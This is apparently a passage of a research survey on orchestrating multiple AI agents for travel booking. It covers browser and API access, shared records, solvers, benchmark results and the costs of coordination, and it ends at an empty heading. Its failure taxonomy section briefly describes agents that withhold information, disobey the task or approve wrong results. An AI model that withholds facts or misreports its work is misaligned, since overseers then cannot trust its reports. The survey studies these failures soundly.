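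Software can also check every step automatically. Han's agent records the page's address, the amount of text, the number of elements and a few other features before and after each action. If nothing has changed, the software reports to the model which element the click hit. At first, the check ignored pages embedded within the main page, so it reported that successful clicks there had no effect, and the model abandoned actions that had worked. Accurate reports alone did not change the model's behaviour, so Han also had the software limit how often the model could use certain actions. Han used the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, for all four entries in a competition on live websites, and the score rose from 31 to 57 out of 100 as the surrounding software improved.

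### How often flight searches failed in Microsoft's data

Microsoft trained Fara-7B on many examples of successful web tasks, which it generated with a larger system built on Magentic-One. That system's browser agent used accessibility trees and screenshots with numbered elements. Flight tasks were among the hardest for the system.

| Task | Broke off with an error | Finished or ran out of budget | Verified as successful | Average actions in successful attempts |
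|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 84% | 16% | 3% | 21.3 |
| Flights, managed browser | 78% | 22% | 11% | 25.2 |
| Hotels | 79% | 20% | 13% | 28.2 |
| Restaurants | 63% | 37% | 31% | 23.0 |

Successful restaurant tasks took about as many actions as flights, so the number of actions does not explain the gap. Most flight attempts never finished. Of those that did, about a fifth passed verification, or half with the managed browser from Browserbase, a company that hosts browser sessions. For restaurants, more than four-fifths of finished attempts passed. According to *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the successor to Fara-7B, Browserbase's service reduces how often websites block a session. Some of the failures on flight sites were therefore probably due to blocking rather than to calendars or dropdowns.

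Three models judged each finished attempt. The first checked whether the actions and final answer matched the task. The second wrote a list of criteria, awarded points for each and required at least 80% of the total. The third compared the final answer with the most informative screenshots to catch invented details. None of them required a purchase, because the system had to stop at any critical point, meaning a step that needs the user's consent or personal data. A flight booking therefore counted as successful if the system found the right flight and went as far as it could without permission.

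The judges agreed with people 83.3% of the time and passed about one in six failed attempts (a false positive rate of 16.7%). At that rate, wrong approvals among the 16% of flight attempts that ended without an error could account for up to 2.7 of the 3 percentage points. The rate is an average over many kinds of task, so the true effect on flights may be much smaller, but judges this imprecise can't reliably measure a figure as low as 3%.

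These results are for the system that generated the data. The finished Fara-7B works without an orchestrator, and it completed 37.9% of 51 flight tasks in Microsoft's own benchmark. That figure is not comparable with the earlier one, because the benchmark restarted an attempt up to five times if the browser failed.

### A planner that cannot click

A flight search can fail even when each step is fairly reliable. If the worker has to get six settings right and has a 95% chance on each, it gets all six right about 74% of the time. Pham-Dinh and colleagues observed this pattern in their ten agents, which averaged 62% success on one-step tasks. The success rate fell with each additional step, almost exactly as multiplying the per-step rates predicts.

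Researchers trained a small model on single steps, such as filtering a list or filling in a form. They built 65 artificial websites around 37 of these basic interactions and generated 3,128 verified examples. After training, the model's success rate on single steps on sites it had never seen rose from 55.3% to 80.3%. But it did no better on full tasks, because it tended to stop after completing one step.

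The solution was to add a planner, which sees a screenshot, the page's address and a list of elements but cannot act on the page. At each turn it either gives a final answer or delegates one step, with a short instruction and a label for the kind of skill required. For the Lisbon search, it might delegate "set the number of adults to 2" as a selection step. The executor then has up to 15 actions to complete the step, and reports what it did and whether the page changed. A single executor, trained on all the skills, performs every step on the page. The untrained model, Qwen3.5-4B, serves as the planner and also handles steps that only require reading and reasoning.

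The table below gives success rates on full tasks. The first column covers artificial sites excluded from training, and the other three cover existing benchmarks.

| System | Unseen artificial sites | WebArena-Lite | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, untrained | 38.7% | 27.1% | 45.5% | 17.9% |
| Single agent, trained on steps | 39.2% | 20.3% | 32.8% | 8.6% |
| Planner, untrained executor | 45.2% | 30.7% | 59.9% | 21.8% |
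| Planner, executor trained on whole tasks | 47.8% | 34.2% | 62.1% | 23.2% |
| Planner, executor trained on steps | 58.1% | 36.4% | 65.5% | 33.9% |

Training on single steps (second row) made the agent worse on all three outside benchmarks until a planner took over deciding what to do next. Most of the gain came from the planner on WebVoyager and from the training on Online-Mind2Web. Training on single steps also beat training on whole tasks in every column, but only the lead on Online-Mind2Web is statistically reliable given the number of comparisons.

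All of this concerns a model with 4 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and larger models may not need the help. For *Fara-1.5*, Microsoft replaced the orchestrated system that generated its training data with a single agent running on GPT-5.4, and success on Online-Mind2Web rose from 67% to 83%. Microsoft probably switched to a stronger model at the same time, so the rise does not show that removing the orchestrator helped.

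### Browser or API

An API removes the calendar and the dropdown altogether, because the agent sends the dates and the number of passengers as labelled values.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is an open standard for connecting models to external services. A company runs an MCP server, which gives the agent a list of tools with each tool's description and required inputs. An airline's server might offer tools for searching flights, reading fare rules and making bookings.

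The New Distribution Capability (NDC), a standard that the airlines' trade body, the International Air Transport Association, launched in 2012, defines what a flight offer contains, which MCP does not. Traditionally, airlines publish their fares and schedules, and reservation networks such as Amadeus and Sabre combine these into offers for travel agencies. With NDC, the seller sends the airline the route, dates and passengers, and the airline itself returns offers with prices, baggage allowances and conditions. The seller can then confirm the price of one offer and create an order. A travel company could run an MCP server in front of its NDC connections, so that the agent makes a simple call and ordinary software exchanges the detailed messages with the airline.

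The browser's main advantage is that it covers more sites and actions than APIs do. NDC, for example, is an airline standard, so it would not help with Hotel X, and an airline may support only part of it. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (2025) argues that the APIs behind websites offer far fewer actions than the pages do. It also warns that an agent with a powerful API key may bypass protections such as password prompts and two-factor authentication.

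API and browser access also differ in who controls the connection. An airline decides which sellers may use its API, what they can do with it and when to withdraw access. A browser agent uses public pages, so it needs no technical arrangement with the airline. The airline can still redesign those pages or block the agent without notice, although whether it may lawfully block agents is a separate question.

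The best speed comparison comes from shopping. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2025) tested agents in four simulated online shops on 91 tasks, from finding products to checking out. Averaged over four models, the browser agents took 291 seconds per task, while the MCP agents took 62 seconds and cost about half as much. The browser agents completed 57% of the tasks and the MCP agents 62%. Part of this difference may come from search, since the MCP servers matched products by meaning while the browser agents had to use each shop's ordinary search box.

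The MCP agents' advantage almost disappeared when the task was to find the cheapest suitable product. Their errors were mostly in choosing which offers to return. In a detailed review of two of the models, the agents returned 330 offers they should have left out and missed 99 they should have included. An API would prevent a worker from clicking the wrong date, but the worker could still recommend the wrong hotel.

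### Why systems mix the two

*Beyond Browsing* (2024), an early test of using the browser as a backup for missing or incomplete APIs, found that on every site in the WebArena benchmark, an agent that could use both outperformed agents that could use only one.

More recent results are less clear. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala et al., 2026) compared four kinds of agent on 729 tasks in business software. One used ready-made MCP tools, one used a browser, one wrote its own code to call the APIs directly, and one could both use a browser and write code.

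| Route | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Cost per task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP tools | 32.9% | $0.51 | 39.2% | $0.58 |
| Browser | 72.2% | $3.29 | 79.9% | $3.97 |
| Direct API | 72.7% | $0.56 | 78.7% | $1.22 |
| Direct API and browser | 72.0% | $1.94 | 81.4% | $2.22 |

The poor result for MCP is due more to the available tools than to the protocol. One platform had 83 narrow tools that did not cover many of the tasks, and a single general-purpose tool closed most of the gap. A travel company would create the same problem if it offered a tool for searching flights but none for reading the fare rules.

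Access to both the API and the browser helped only the stronger model, and only slightly, though a much larger gain was possible. On the ServiceNow platform, Sonnet 4.6 solved 55 tasks with the direct API but not the browser, and 51 with the browser but not the API. Several of the tasks where the browser did better involved features that exist mainly on screen, such as charts. An agent that always chose the right route would have succeeded on 89.1% of the tasks, but the agent with access to both succeeded on 72.1%. It used the browser for 82% of its actions, although its instructions told it to prefer the API for work with data. It took 30 to 50 browser actions to filter a list, often using up its whole allowance, when a few API calls would have been enough.

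Bechard and colleagues work for ServiceNow, and their result may not fully apply to travel because business software, unlike travel, has APIs for nearly everything. Still, the result suggests that an agent should not always choose for itself between an API and a browser. In the Lisbon trip, the orchestrator could give the flight worker only an API and give a browser to the worker checking a small hotel's cancellation terms. Bechard and colleagues did not test fixed rules of this kind.

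## How agents share findings and reconcile conflicting constraints

Even if both workers read the right pages correctly, their results may not fit together. For the Lisbon trip, the two flights and two hotels they found make four combinations.

| Combination | Total | Lands before the reception | Refundable hotel | Within $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with X | $2,040 | Yes | Yes | No |
| B with X | $1,780 | No | Yes | Yes |
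| A with Y | $1,890 | Yes | No | Yes |
| B with Y | $1,630 | No | No | Yes |

None of the four is acceptable, but neither worker can discover this, because the flight worker has no hotel prices and the hotel worker has no fares. The orchestrator has both, so it can first send the workers back to look for a refundable hotel at $650 or less, or for a flight that lands in time and costs no more than $1,310. If they find neither, it has to ask the user, since only the travellers know whether they would rather spend more, miss the reception or give up the refund. It should list those choices with their prices. Here the user raises the budget to $2,100, and the trip becomes Flight A with Hotel X.

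The orchestrator then has to replace the old limit wherever it appears. If the hotel worker's instruction is still based on a $2,000 budget, the worker may keep rejecting Hotel X.

### How a summary can hide the conflict

The orchestrator can consider that question only if the workers' reports include the relevant facts. Suppose the flight worker reports that the best fare is $1,090 on Flight B but omits the landing time. With Hotel X, the trip totals $1,780 and looks good. Every figure in the report is correct, so rechecking the prices would not reveal the problem.

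The orchestrator can also create the problem by dividing the budget too early. If it allots $1,200 to flights and $800 to the hotel, the flight worker discards Flight A and reports only Flight B. The orchestrator then has no information showing that a trip $40 over budget would meet every other condition.

Longer reports would help, but they fill the orchestrator's context window, which dividing the work was meant to prevent. Researchers have therefore tried storing the findings in a shared record outside the conversation and having ordinary software, rather than the model, do some of the checking.

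### Many constraints or all of them

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark that most of this research uses. It has 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days, including 180 for validation and 1,000 for testing. The agent must choose transport, lodging, meals and attractions for the whole trip, using six search tools and a fixed database of nearly four million records, most of them flights.

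The benchmark scores plans on two kinds of constraint. Hard constraints come from the request and cover the budget, room type, house rules, cuisine and means of transport. Commonsense constraints apply even though the user never mentions them. For example, the plan must not repeat a restaurant, must respect a hotel's minimum stay and must include only places and flights in the database.

Evaluations can also count successes in different ways. The micro pass rate is the share of constraints that the plans satisfy. The macro pass rate is the share of plans that satisfy every constraint of one kind, and the final pass rate is the share that satisfy every constraint of both kinds. The first three combinations in the Lisbon table each meet two of the three conditions, so together they would have a micro pass rate of 67% and a macro pass rate of zero.

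The original tests showed a similarly large gap. GPT-4 Turbo satisfied 80.6% of the commonsense constraints on the test set when given all the necessary information in advance, but only 15.2% of its plans satisfied all of them. Its final pass rate was 4.4%, which fell to 0.6% when the model had to search for the information itself.

However, TravelPlanner cannot test the Lisbon conflict, because every request in it has a solution. Annotators wrote a valid plan for each request, and Xie and colleagues set the budget based on that plan's cost.

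### A shared notebook

*Analyzing Information Sharing and Coordination in Multi-Agent Planning* (Ou, Vaduguru and Fried, 2025) uses TravelPlanner to test a shared record and an orchestrator separately. The system has four expert agents, one each for transport, hotels, restaurants and attractions. Each expert searches with its own tools and posts its recommendations in a conversation that all the agents can read. The other experts don't see its raw search results, but the software copies them into a notebook. A compiler agent then reads the request, the conversation and the notebook and writes the itinerary, which it revises with help from a critic.

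In the simpler version, the experts speak in a fixed order. In the other, an orchestrator chooses who speaks next and can return to an expert that has already spoken. The orchestrator reads the conversation but not the notebook.

| System | Final pass rate, GPT-4o | Final pass rate, Claude Sonnet 4 | Plans delivered, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.25% | 7.5% | 91.25% |
| Fixed order, no notebook | 1.25% | Not reported | Not reported |
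| Fixed order with notebook | 5% | 15% | 96.25% |
| Orchestrator with notebook | 6.25% | 25% | 87.5% |

The notebook helps because exact names and numbers get lost in a long conversation. Without it, 17.5% of the plans included at least one place or flight that was not in the database. Adding it cut errors in flight numbers by more than half.

The orchestrator has an advantage because it can reopen a decision. It sent the conversation back to the transport expert 0.66 times per task on average and to the hotel expert 0.63 times, but hardly ever to the other two. The share of constraints that failed fell from 24.5% to 11.0% for hotels and from 18.2% to 13.2% for transport, while restaurant failures rose slightly.

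These gains are uncertain because the test was probably small. Ou and colleagues do not state how many requests they used, but every pass rate is a multiple of 1.25%, so there were probably 80. If so, the notebook raised the number of successful plans from one to four, and with GPT-4o the orchestrator added one more. With Claude Sonnet 4, the orchestrator raised the number from 12 to 20, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in nine if the two sets of runs were independent. The lead over the single agent, 20 plans to 6, is too large to attribute to chance, but it combines the effects of the experts, the notebook, the orchestrator and different prompts. The best evidence for the notebook is the rise in the share of individual hard constraints satisfied, from 12.9% to 39.8%.

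The orchestrator's system delivered fewer plans because some conversations reached their limit before the compiler had finished. A missing itinerary does less harm than a wrong one that somebody books. But, again assuming 80 requests, 50 of the 70 plans it delivered broke at least one constraint.

Hiding the notebook from the orchestrator would be risky in the Lisbon case. If the flight expert recommended only Flight B in the conversation, the orchestrator would have no reason to ask about Flight A. The compiler could find Flight A in the notebook, but normally only after the experts had finished.

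### A shared budget and stricter reports

A notebook stores findings but does not prevent two agents from spending the same money. *HiMAP-Travel* (Bui, Li and Liu, 2026) addresses this with a shared record of the money left, the places already chosen and the means of transport. A coordinator divides a trip into days, and several planners work on different days at once. Before a planner can commit to a choice, an ordinary program checks it against the record. If a day proves impossible, the program can undo the commitments, and the planner sends the coordinator a short report with fixed fields. In the Lisbon case, the exchange might look like this:

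```
commit Flight A, $1,350    accepted, $650 left
commit Hotel X, $690       rejected, $40 over
report: status = infeasible
        deficit = 40
        violation_type = budget
```

The missing $40 now reaches the coordinator as a number, whereas a written summary might have left it out. But the result still depends on what each worker has been told. If the hotel worker commits first, the program rejects Flight A. A flight worker that was never told about the reception would then commit to Flight B, and the program would accept that booking because it checks shared resources, not arrival times.

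Bui and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for the task. The system using it reached a final pass rate of 52.7% on the test set, compared with 44.0% for a single agent with the same model, training method and tools. Removing the shared record lowered the validation score by 9.6 points, and removing the planners' ability to reject an impossible day lowered it by 3.9 points.

On five-day trips, the single agent met the budget 98% of the time on day one but 42% on day five, while HiMAP-Travel's rate fell from 99% to 91%. Bui and colleagues attribute the single agent's decline to its growing context, in which the budget stated at the start loses influence. Part of the decline may simply be due to accumulated spending, which makes an overspend more likely to appear late in a trip.

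A system can also learn what a worker's report should contain. *AutoRefine* (Qiu, Gao et al., 2026) compares failed and successful attempts and turns the differences into rules, procedures or new sub-agents. In TravelPlanner, agents repeatedly chose lodging after checking only part of the list. AutoRefine produced a lodging sub-agent that checks every listing and returns either a selection with its cost calculation or the exact reasons why nothing fits, so it cannot report success after a partial search. A hotel worker built this way would report that Hotel Y is $150 cheaper but not refundable, which is the information the orchestrator needs.

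### Handing the constraints to a solver

Even with shared records, a model still has to find a combination of options that meets all the constraints. In *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (2024), Hao, Zhang and colleagues give that job to a solver, a program that either finds values that meet a set of conditions or proves that none exist. The language model translates the request into steps and then into code, and the solver does the search.

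For the Lisbon trip, let `a`, `b`, `x` and `y` each equal 1 if the trip includes the corresponding flight or hotel and 0 otherwise.

```
a + b = 1                                (one flight)
x + y = 1                                (one hotel)
1350a + 1090b + 690x + 540y <= 2000      (budget)
b = 0                                    (land before the reception)
y = 0                                    (refundable hotel)
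```

The last two lines rule out Flight B and Hotel Y, so `a` and `x` must both be 1. The cost is then 1,350 + 690 = 2,040, which exceeds the budget of 2,000. The solver reports that no solution exists and can return a set of constraints that cannot all hold, called an unsatisfiable core. Here the core includes the budget, the arrival time and the refund, and relaxing any one of them gives a valid trip, so these are the three choices to put to the user. Once the user accepts a higher budget, the system changes 2,000 to 2,100, and the solver returns Flight A with Hotel X.

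This method reached 93.9% on TravelPlanner's test set when Claude 3 Opus wrote the code. OpenAI's o1-preview, a stronger model, scored 10.0% on the validation set without a solver, even when given all the information.

Hao and colleagues also tested the system on 51 requests that had no solution, 39 in a new set of international trips and 12 adapted from TravelPlanner. The model read the solver's reasons for rejecting each request, looked for alternatives and suggested changes to the request. Simulated users responded to these suggestions, and most had one condition they refused to give up. Within 20 rounds, the system found a feasible plan for an average of 81.6% of the international requests and 91.7% of the TravelPlanner ones. Real travellers would probably be harder to satisfy. For example, the system can suggest a different destination, but that wouldn't help someone who has to attend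 an event in Lisbon.

The solver's proof covers only what the model has written down. If the model leaves out `y = 0`, the solver returns Flight A with Hotel Y, a plan that satisfies every constraint it was given but is wrong for these travellers. The solver also needs clean data, so something must first turn "free cancellation until Tuesday" into a yes or a no. Hao and colleagues had to write examples by hand to teach the model how to encode TravelPlanner's constraints. Speed was a smaller problem, since the solver took 38 seconds on average for the validation requests it solved, and only 1.3% of all requests exceeded the 30-minute limit.

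*ATLAS* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that formulates the problem in much the same way but uses a language model as the checker. The checker can judge a plan valid, invalid or impossible with the options found so far. If it judges the plan impossible, another agent works out what information is missing and starts a new search. Three rounds of checking raised the validation score from 20.6% to 31.1%. Rechecking does little good when the hotel that would fix a plan is missing from the results, and adding new searches raised the score further, to 44.4%.

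### TravelPlanner scores in 2026

The solver's score from 2024 is still higher than those of the language-model agents from 2026.

| System | How it handles constraints | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues, 2024 | Formal solver | 93.3% |
| Qiu and colleagues, 2026 | Learned rules, procedures and sub-agents | 80.6% |
| Jeong and colleagues, 2026 | Checks one condition at a time | 65.6% |
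| Bui and colleagues, 2026 | Shared record of spending and choices | 52.8% |
| Choi and colleagues, 2025 | Model as checker, with new searches | 44.4% |

The scores from Hao, Bui and Choi and their colleagues are for the 180-request validation set, and the other two scores are consistent with that set. The systems use different models, so the table is not a fair ranking of methods. Qiu and colleagues tested their method and competing ones with GPT-5.6-terra. Their method scored about 30 points higher than the best competing one, which scored 50.0%. That gain is better evidence for their approach than its place in the table.

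The score of 65.6% needs a further caution because software did part of the work that other systems leave to the agent. *State-Centric Decision Process* (Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues, 2026) has an agent state what should be true after its next action, act, and then check the result before it continues. On TravelPlanner, however, the software removed options that broke the budget or other constraints before the model chose from the rest.

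### Impossible requests and changed minds

*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes impossible requests, which TravelPlanner leaves out. Of its 800 requests, 267 have no valid plan because the user wants a hotel, attraction or type of car that does not exist, no flight serves a required route, or the budget is below the lowest possible cost. To score on these, an agent must refuse and give the right reason. GPT-5.6 did so 97.0% of the time, but it produced a fully valid plan for only 46.2% of the requests that had one, and the median for the 15 agents tested was 6.6%.

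GPT-5.6 failed mainly on needs the traveller had not stated, such as facilities for children. It missed at least one in 53.7% of the tasks where such needs applied, while its next most common failure, impossible travel times within a day, affected 13.3%. The benchmark gives each type of traveller a fixed list of facilities, so some of these misses may reflect disagreement about what a family or an older traveller wants.

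The 97.0% is encouraging for the Lisbon case, but a refusal that only cited the budget would get full marks on TREK even if it didn't mention the missing $40.

Conditions that arrive one at a time are harder to handle. In a version of TravelPlanner that reveals some constraints later in the conversation, Bui and colleagues' system passed 44.3% of requests when one constraint came late and 37.4% when two did. Newer benchmarks also let the user change an earlier request. The simulated user in *TRIP-Bench* (2026) can add instructions, modify old ones and report problems. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) includes five small tasks in which a traveller changes a requirement and the assistant has to update its recommendation. *Trip+* (2026) also records which earlier commitments must still hold after each change. In the Lisbon trip, the traveller still needs a refundable hotel if the budget rises, but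 an agent that planned again from the new figure alone might overlook this.

Live prices are rarer in these tests because a benchmark with changing data is hard to repeat. TREK uses invented records and Trip+ a fixed snapshot. Choi and colleagues ran ATLAS with live Google searches in August 2025, and told it after each attempt which constraints it had broken. Its pass rate rose from 26.1% to 83.9% after three rounds of feedback, while a single agent reached 27.2%. A real traveller might not notice the broken constraints or have time for three rounds. If the fare for Flight A rose by more than $60 while the user was deciding, even the new budget of $2,100 would be too low.

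## When central orchestration helps and what it costs

Many of the orchestrated systems described so far beat a single agent, but they often made more model calls. A single agent might have done equally well with the same resources, so a fair comparison has to hold them constant.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared 260 configurations, each a combination of one model, one benchmark and one way of organizing the agents. They tested a single agent and four kinds of team, which differ in who may message whom. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and gave every system the same tools and task instructions. They allowed the single agent more rounds because a team can work on several things at once.

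| Architecture | Who may message whom |
|---|---|
| Independent | Each agent sends its result to an aggregator; agents never message each other |
| Centralized | The orchestrator and each worker exchange messages; workers never message each other |
| Decentralized | Every agent may message every other agent; there is no orchestrator |
| Hybrid | The orchestrator and workers exchange messages, and workers may send some to each other |

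The aggregator in an independent system only joins the agents' results. For the Lisbon trip, the user would get a list of flights and a list of hotels, and no agent would add up the prices. In a decentralized system, the agents debate until they agree. Most of the systems in earlier sections are centralized. The four travel experts that shared a notebook were closer to a hybrid, because they could read one another's recommendations.

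### Results on six kinds of task

The table below compares a centralized system with a single agent, averaged over the models. The changes are relative, so +80.8% means that success on financial analysis rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent's success | Change with a centralized system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web browsing | 31.8% | +0.2% |
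| WorkBench | Workplace tasks | 62.9% | -1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52.2% | -3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | -19.2% |
| PlanCraft | Sequential planning | 56.8% | -50.3% |

Decentralized teams did better than centralized ones on web browsing (+9.2%) and workplace tasks (+5.6%). Across all six benchmarks and four kinds of team, extra agents changed performance by an average of only -0.3%, although they had a large effect on particular tasks.

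The agents' trajectories help explain the two extremes. In PlanCraft, an agent makes objects in the video game Minecraft. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralized system assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, an inventory check to a second and the crafting to a third. The lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had real work to do, and the other two used up part of a fixed budget.

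Financial analysis divides more naturally into separate tasks. A single agent searched the news and then company filings, and covered neither in much depth. An orchestrator could give news and regulation to one worker, filings to another and the company's operations to a third, and then combine their findings.

Booking a trip involves some work that agents can divide and some that must be done in sequence. Searching for flights and hotels is most like financial analysis, since two workers can gather prices separately and the orchestrator can combine them, but it is harder to divide because the flight and hotel share one budget. Finding one obscure fact, such as how late a small hotel's front desk stays open, is closer to the web-browsing benchmark. Adding the confirmed trip to a calendar is an ordinary workplace task. Filling in an airline's booking form is most like PlanCraft, because each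 page depends on the choices made on the one before, and a second agent would have little to do. These comparisons are analogies, since none of the six benchmarks includes a booking.

### The cost of coordination

A centralized system took 27.7 turns per task on average, against 7.2 for a single agent. Kim and colleagues call this a message overhead of 285%, but the figure matches the increase in turns, not a count of messages. An average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) gives a centralized system about 170 tokens per turn and a single agent about 670.

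The centralized system probably used more tokens than the matched budget counted. Its overall success rate was nearly the same as the single agent's (46.3% versus 46.6%), but it had less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens. Both findings can be right only if the budget left out some tokens, such as those in the messages that agents had to read. In that case, the teams used more computing power than the single agent, and the comparison slightly favored them.

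Extra agents tended to reduce success once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks. A capable agent leaves fewer mistakes for a team to fix, but the team needs just as much coordination. The threshold is only a rough guide. A centralized system did much worse than a single agent on the command-line tasks, even though the single agent completed less than 45% of them, and a decentralized team did slightly better on the workplace tasks, where the single agent was well above the threshold.

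The statistical support for the threshold is also weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest. It comes from a regression that predicts each configuration's success from features of the model, the task and the team. They call the threshold their most robust finding and cite a p-value of 0.004, but that value belongs to a different term, which shows that teams also tend to do well where single agents do well. The term that produces the threshold has a p-value of 0.105 once the analysis accounts for the similarity of results from the same benchmark.

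The regression's cross-validated R-squared is 0.373, so it explains about 37% of the variation in configurations it was not fitted to. It correctly predicted the best architecture for 87% of those configurations. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier. Two of the benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, used subsets of only 20 tasks, so a single configuration's score on either is typically uncertain by about ±20 percentage points.

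Orchestration did better in a smaller test with three newer models. On web browsing, GPT-5.2 scored 48% in a centralized system and 45% alone, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 44% and 36%, and Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 48% and 34%. For each model, the regression had wrongly predicted that a hybrid team would do best.

### Two measures of error

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized ones 4.4 times. These figures measure trace-level amplification, an estimate of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' trajectories. They don't compare rates of failed tasks, since a single agent already failed 53.4% of the time and no team could fail 17 times as often.

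Task-level amplification, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, was only about 1.1 to 1.3. Calculated from the overall averages, it was 1.18 for independent teams and 1.01 for centralized ones. Trace-level amplification did not significantly predict success once the regression included the other features, so it is of little use for predicting whether a team would book a trip correctly.

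A central orchestrator reduced some kinds of mistake. Agents sometimes failed to use a fact they had already established, which in the Lisbon case might be Flight B's landing time. The rate of this error was 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents and 8.3% for centralized systems. Coordination failures, such as misread messages, occurred at a rate of 1.8% in centralized systems and 12.4% in hybrid ones, which have more channels to manage.

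### What a check is worth

The value of having an orchestrator check its workers can be calculated under simple assumptions. Suppose that a trip has n parallel subtasks, that each goes wrong with probability p, and that one wrong result spoils the trip. The orchestrator catches and corrects a share d of the errors. An error then survives in any one subtask with probability p(1-d), and the subtask ends up right with probability 1-p(1-d). If the errors are independent, the chance that all n subtasks are right is this number multiplied by itself n times, so

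```
chance of failure = 1 - (1 - p(1 - d))^n
```

Suppose the Lisbon travellers also want an airport transfer and travel insurance, making four subtasks, each with a 5% error rate. Without checks, the trip fails 18.5% of the time. If the orchestrator corrects 80% of the errors, the error rate for each subtask falls to 1% and the failure rate for the whole trip falls to 3.9%.

The formula holds only if checking never spoils a correct result. If the orchestrator wrongly changes a share f of the correct results, the error rate for each subtask becomes p(1-d) + (1-p)f. In the example, checking adds more errors than it removes once f exceeds 4.2%. This threshold falls as the workers become more accurate.

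In *PACE*, a framework for comparing teams with single agents, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) proves an equivalent result for agents that discuss their answers. Another round of discussion lowers accuracy if accuracy is already above a level that depends on how often discussion corrects wrong answers and how often it makes right ones wrong. This may help explain why Kim and colleagues found smaller gains where single agents were already strong, but it gives no reason to expect the same 45% threshold everywhere.

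Errors are not independent when they share a cause. If the orchestrator gives every worker the wrong dates, the reports will agree, and a checker with the same dates will approve them all. If this happened on 5% of trips, the failure rate in the example would rise from 3.9% to 8.7%, and better checks of the individual results could not bring it below 5%. A worker and a checker running on the same model may also misread a cancellation policy in the same way.

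Agents can also influence one another's judgment. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes a 2026 case study in which peer criticism led a team to abandon a correct minority view. In another case, later agents in a chain gave a confident estimate without checking whether earlier ones had found any real evidence.

A checker may also be biased. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, examined a system in which a verifier chooses among nine candidate answers. GPT-4o chose the first one more than 45% of the time, so when the candidates disagree, their order can decide the result. A booking system could reduce these risks by giving the checker the user's original request and the web pages instead of the orchestrator's summary.

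### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and Pan (2025) collected 1,642 trajectories from seven multi-agent systems, including Magentic-One, and found failure rates between 41% and 86.7%. Their taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three categories.

| Category | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task; disobeying the assigned role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
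| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
| Verification | Stopping too early; checking too little; checking incorrectly |

Several of these failures already appeared in the Lisbon example. A hotel worker that recommends Hotel Y after being told to find a refundable room disobeys the task. A flight worker that leaves out Flight B's landing time withholds information. An orchestrator that approves the $2,040 trip under a $2,000 limit has checked incorrectly.

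*Think Locally, Explain Globally* applied the taxonomy to agents that carry out investigations and found that incorrect checking separated failures from successes better than any other failure mode. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect checking occurred in 66% of failed attempts and 14% of successful ones. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B, it occurred in 94% and 50%. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because an agent that submits a wrong answer has often approved it first.

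The list is also less complete for agents that belong to different owners. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the taxonomy comes from systems with a shared orchestrator and workspace. When each agent keeps its own private context, some of the modes disappear and others arise, such as an agent never discovering what another can do. A travel agent dealing with a hotel's own agent would be in this position.

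The taxonomy covers only teams of agents, so it cannot be used to tell whether a single agent would have done better. Single agents also repeat steps, ignore instructions and stop too early.

### The case for one agent

In June 2025 Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, published *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), which argues against splitting work among agents at all. Yan gives the example of a request for a copy of the video game Flappy Bird. One agent builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., another builds a bird that moves wrongly, and a third has to combine them. Sending the first two agents the original request would help, but they would still lack the rest of the conversation. Even if they had the whole conversation, they could not see each other's choices while working at the same time, and every action involves choices that nobody specified.

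The Lisbon trip could fail in the same way. Flight A leaves Boston on Wednesday evening and lands on Thursday. If the agent handling the hotel knows only that the travellers leave on Wednesday, it might look for a room from Wednesday night, and the travellers would pay for a night they spend on the plane. To avoid such failures, Yan recommends a single agent with a continuous context, plus a model that condenses the history if the task is very long.

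Information theory supports part of this argument. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, start from the fact that one agent writes its messages to another from the context it has. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, such a message cannot contain more information about the correct answer than the context did:

```
information in the message <= information in the full context
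```

An ideal agent with the full context would do at least as well as one that reads only messages. But real models use long or cluttered contexts poorly, so a worker that removes the clutter can give the next agent more usable information, even though it passes on less in total.

Tran and Kiela gave single agents and teams the same number of thinking tokens on questions that require several linked facts. The single agent was the best system, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens. But no agent had to browse the web, so the test left out the screenshots and booking pages that fill the context of an agent booking travel.

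### The case for a team

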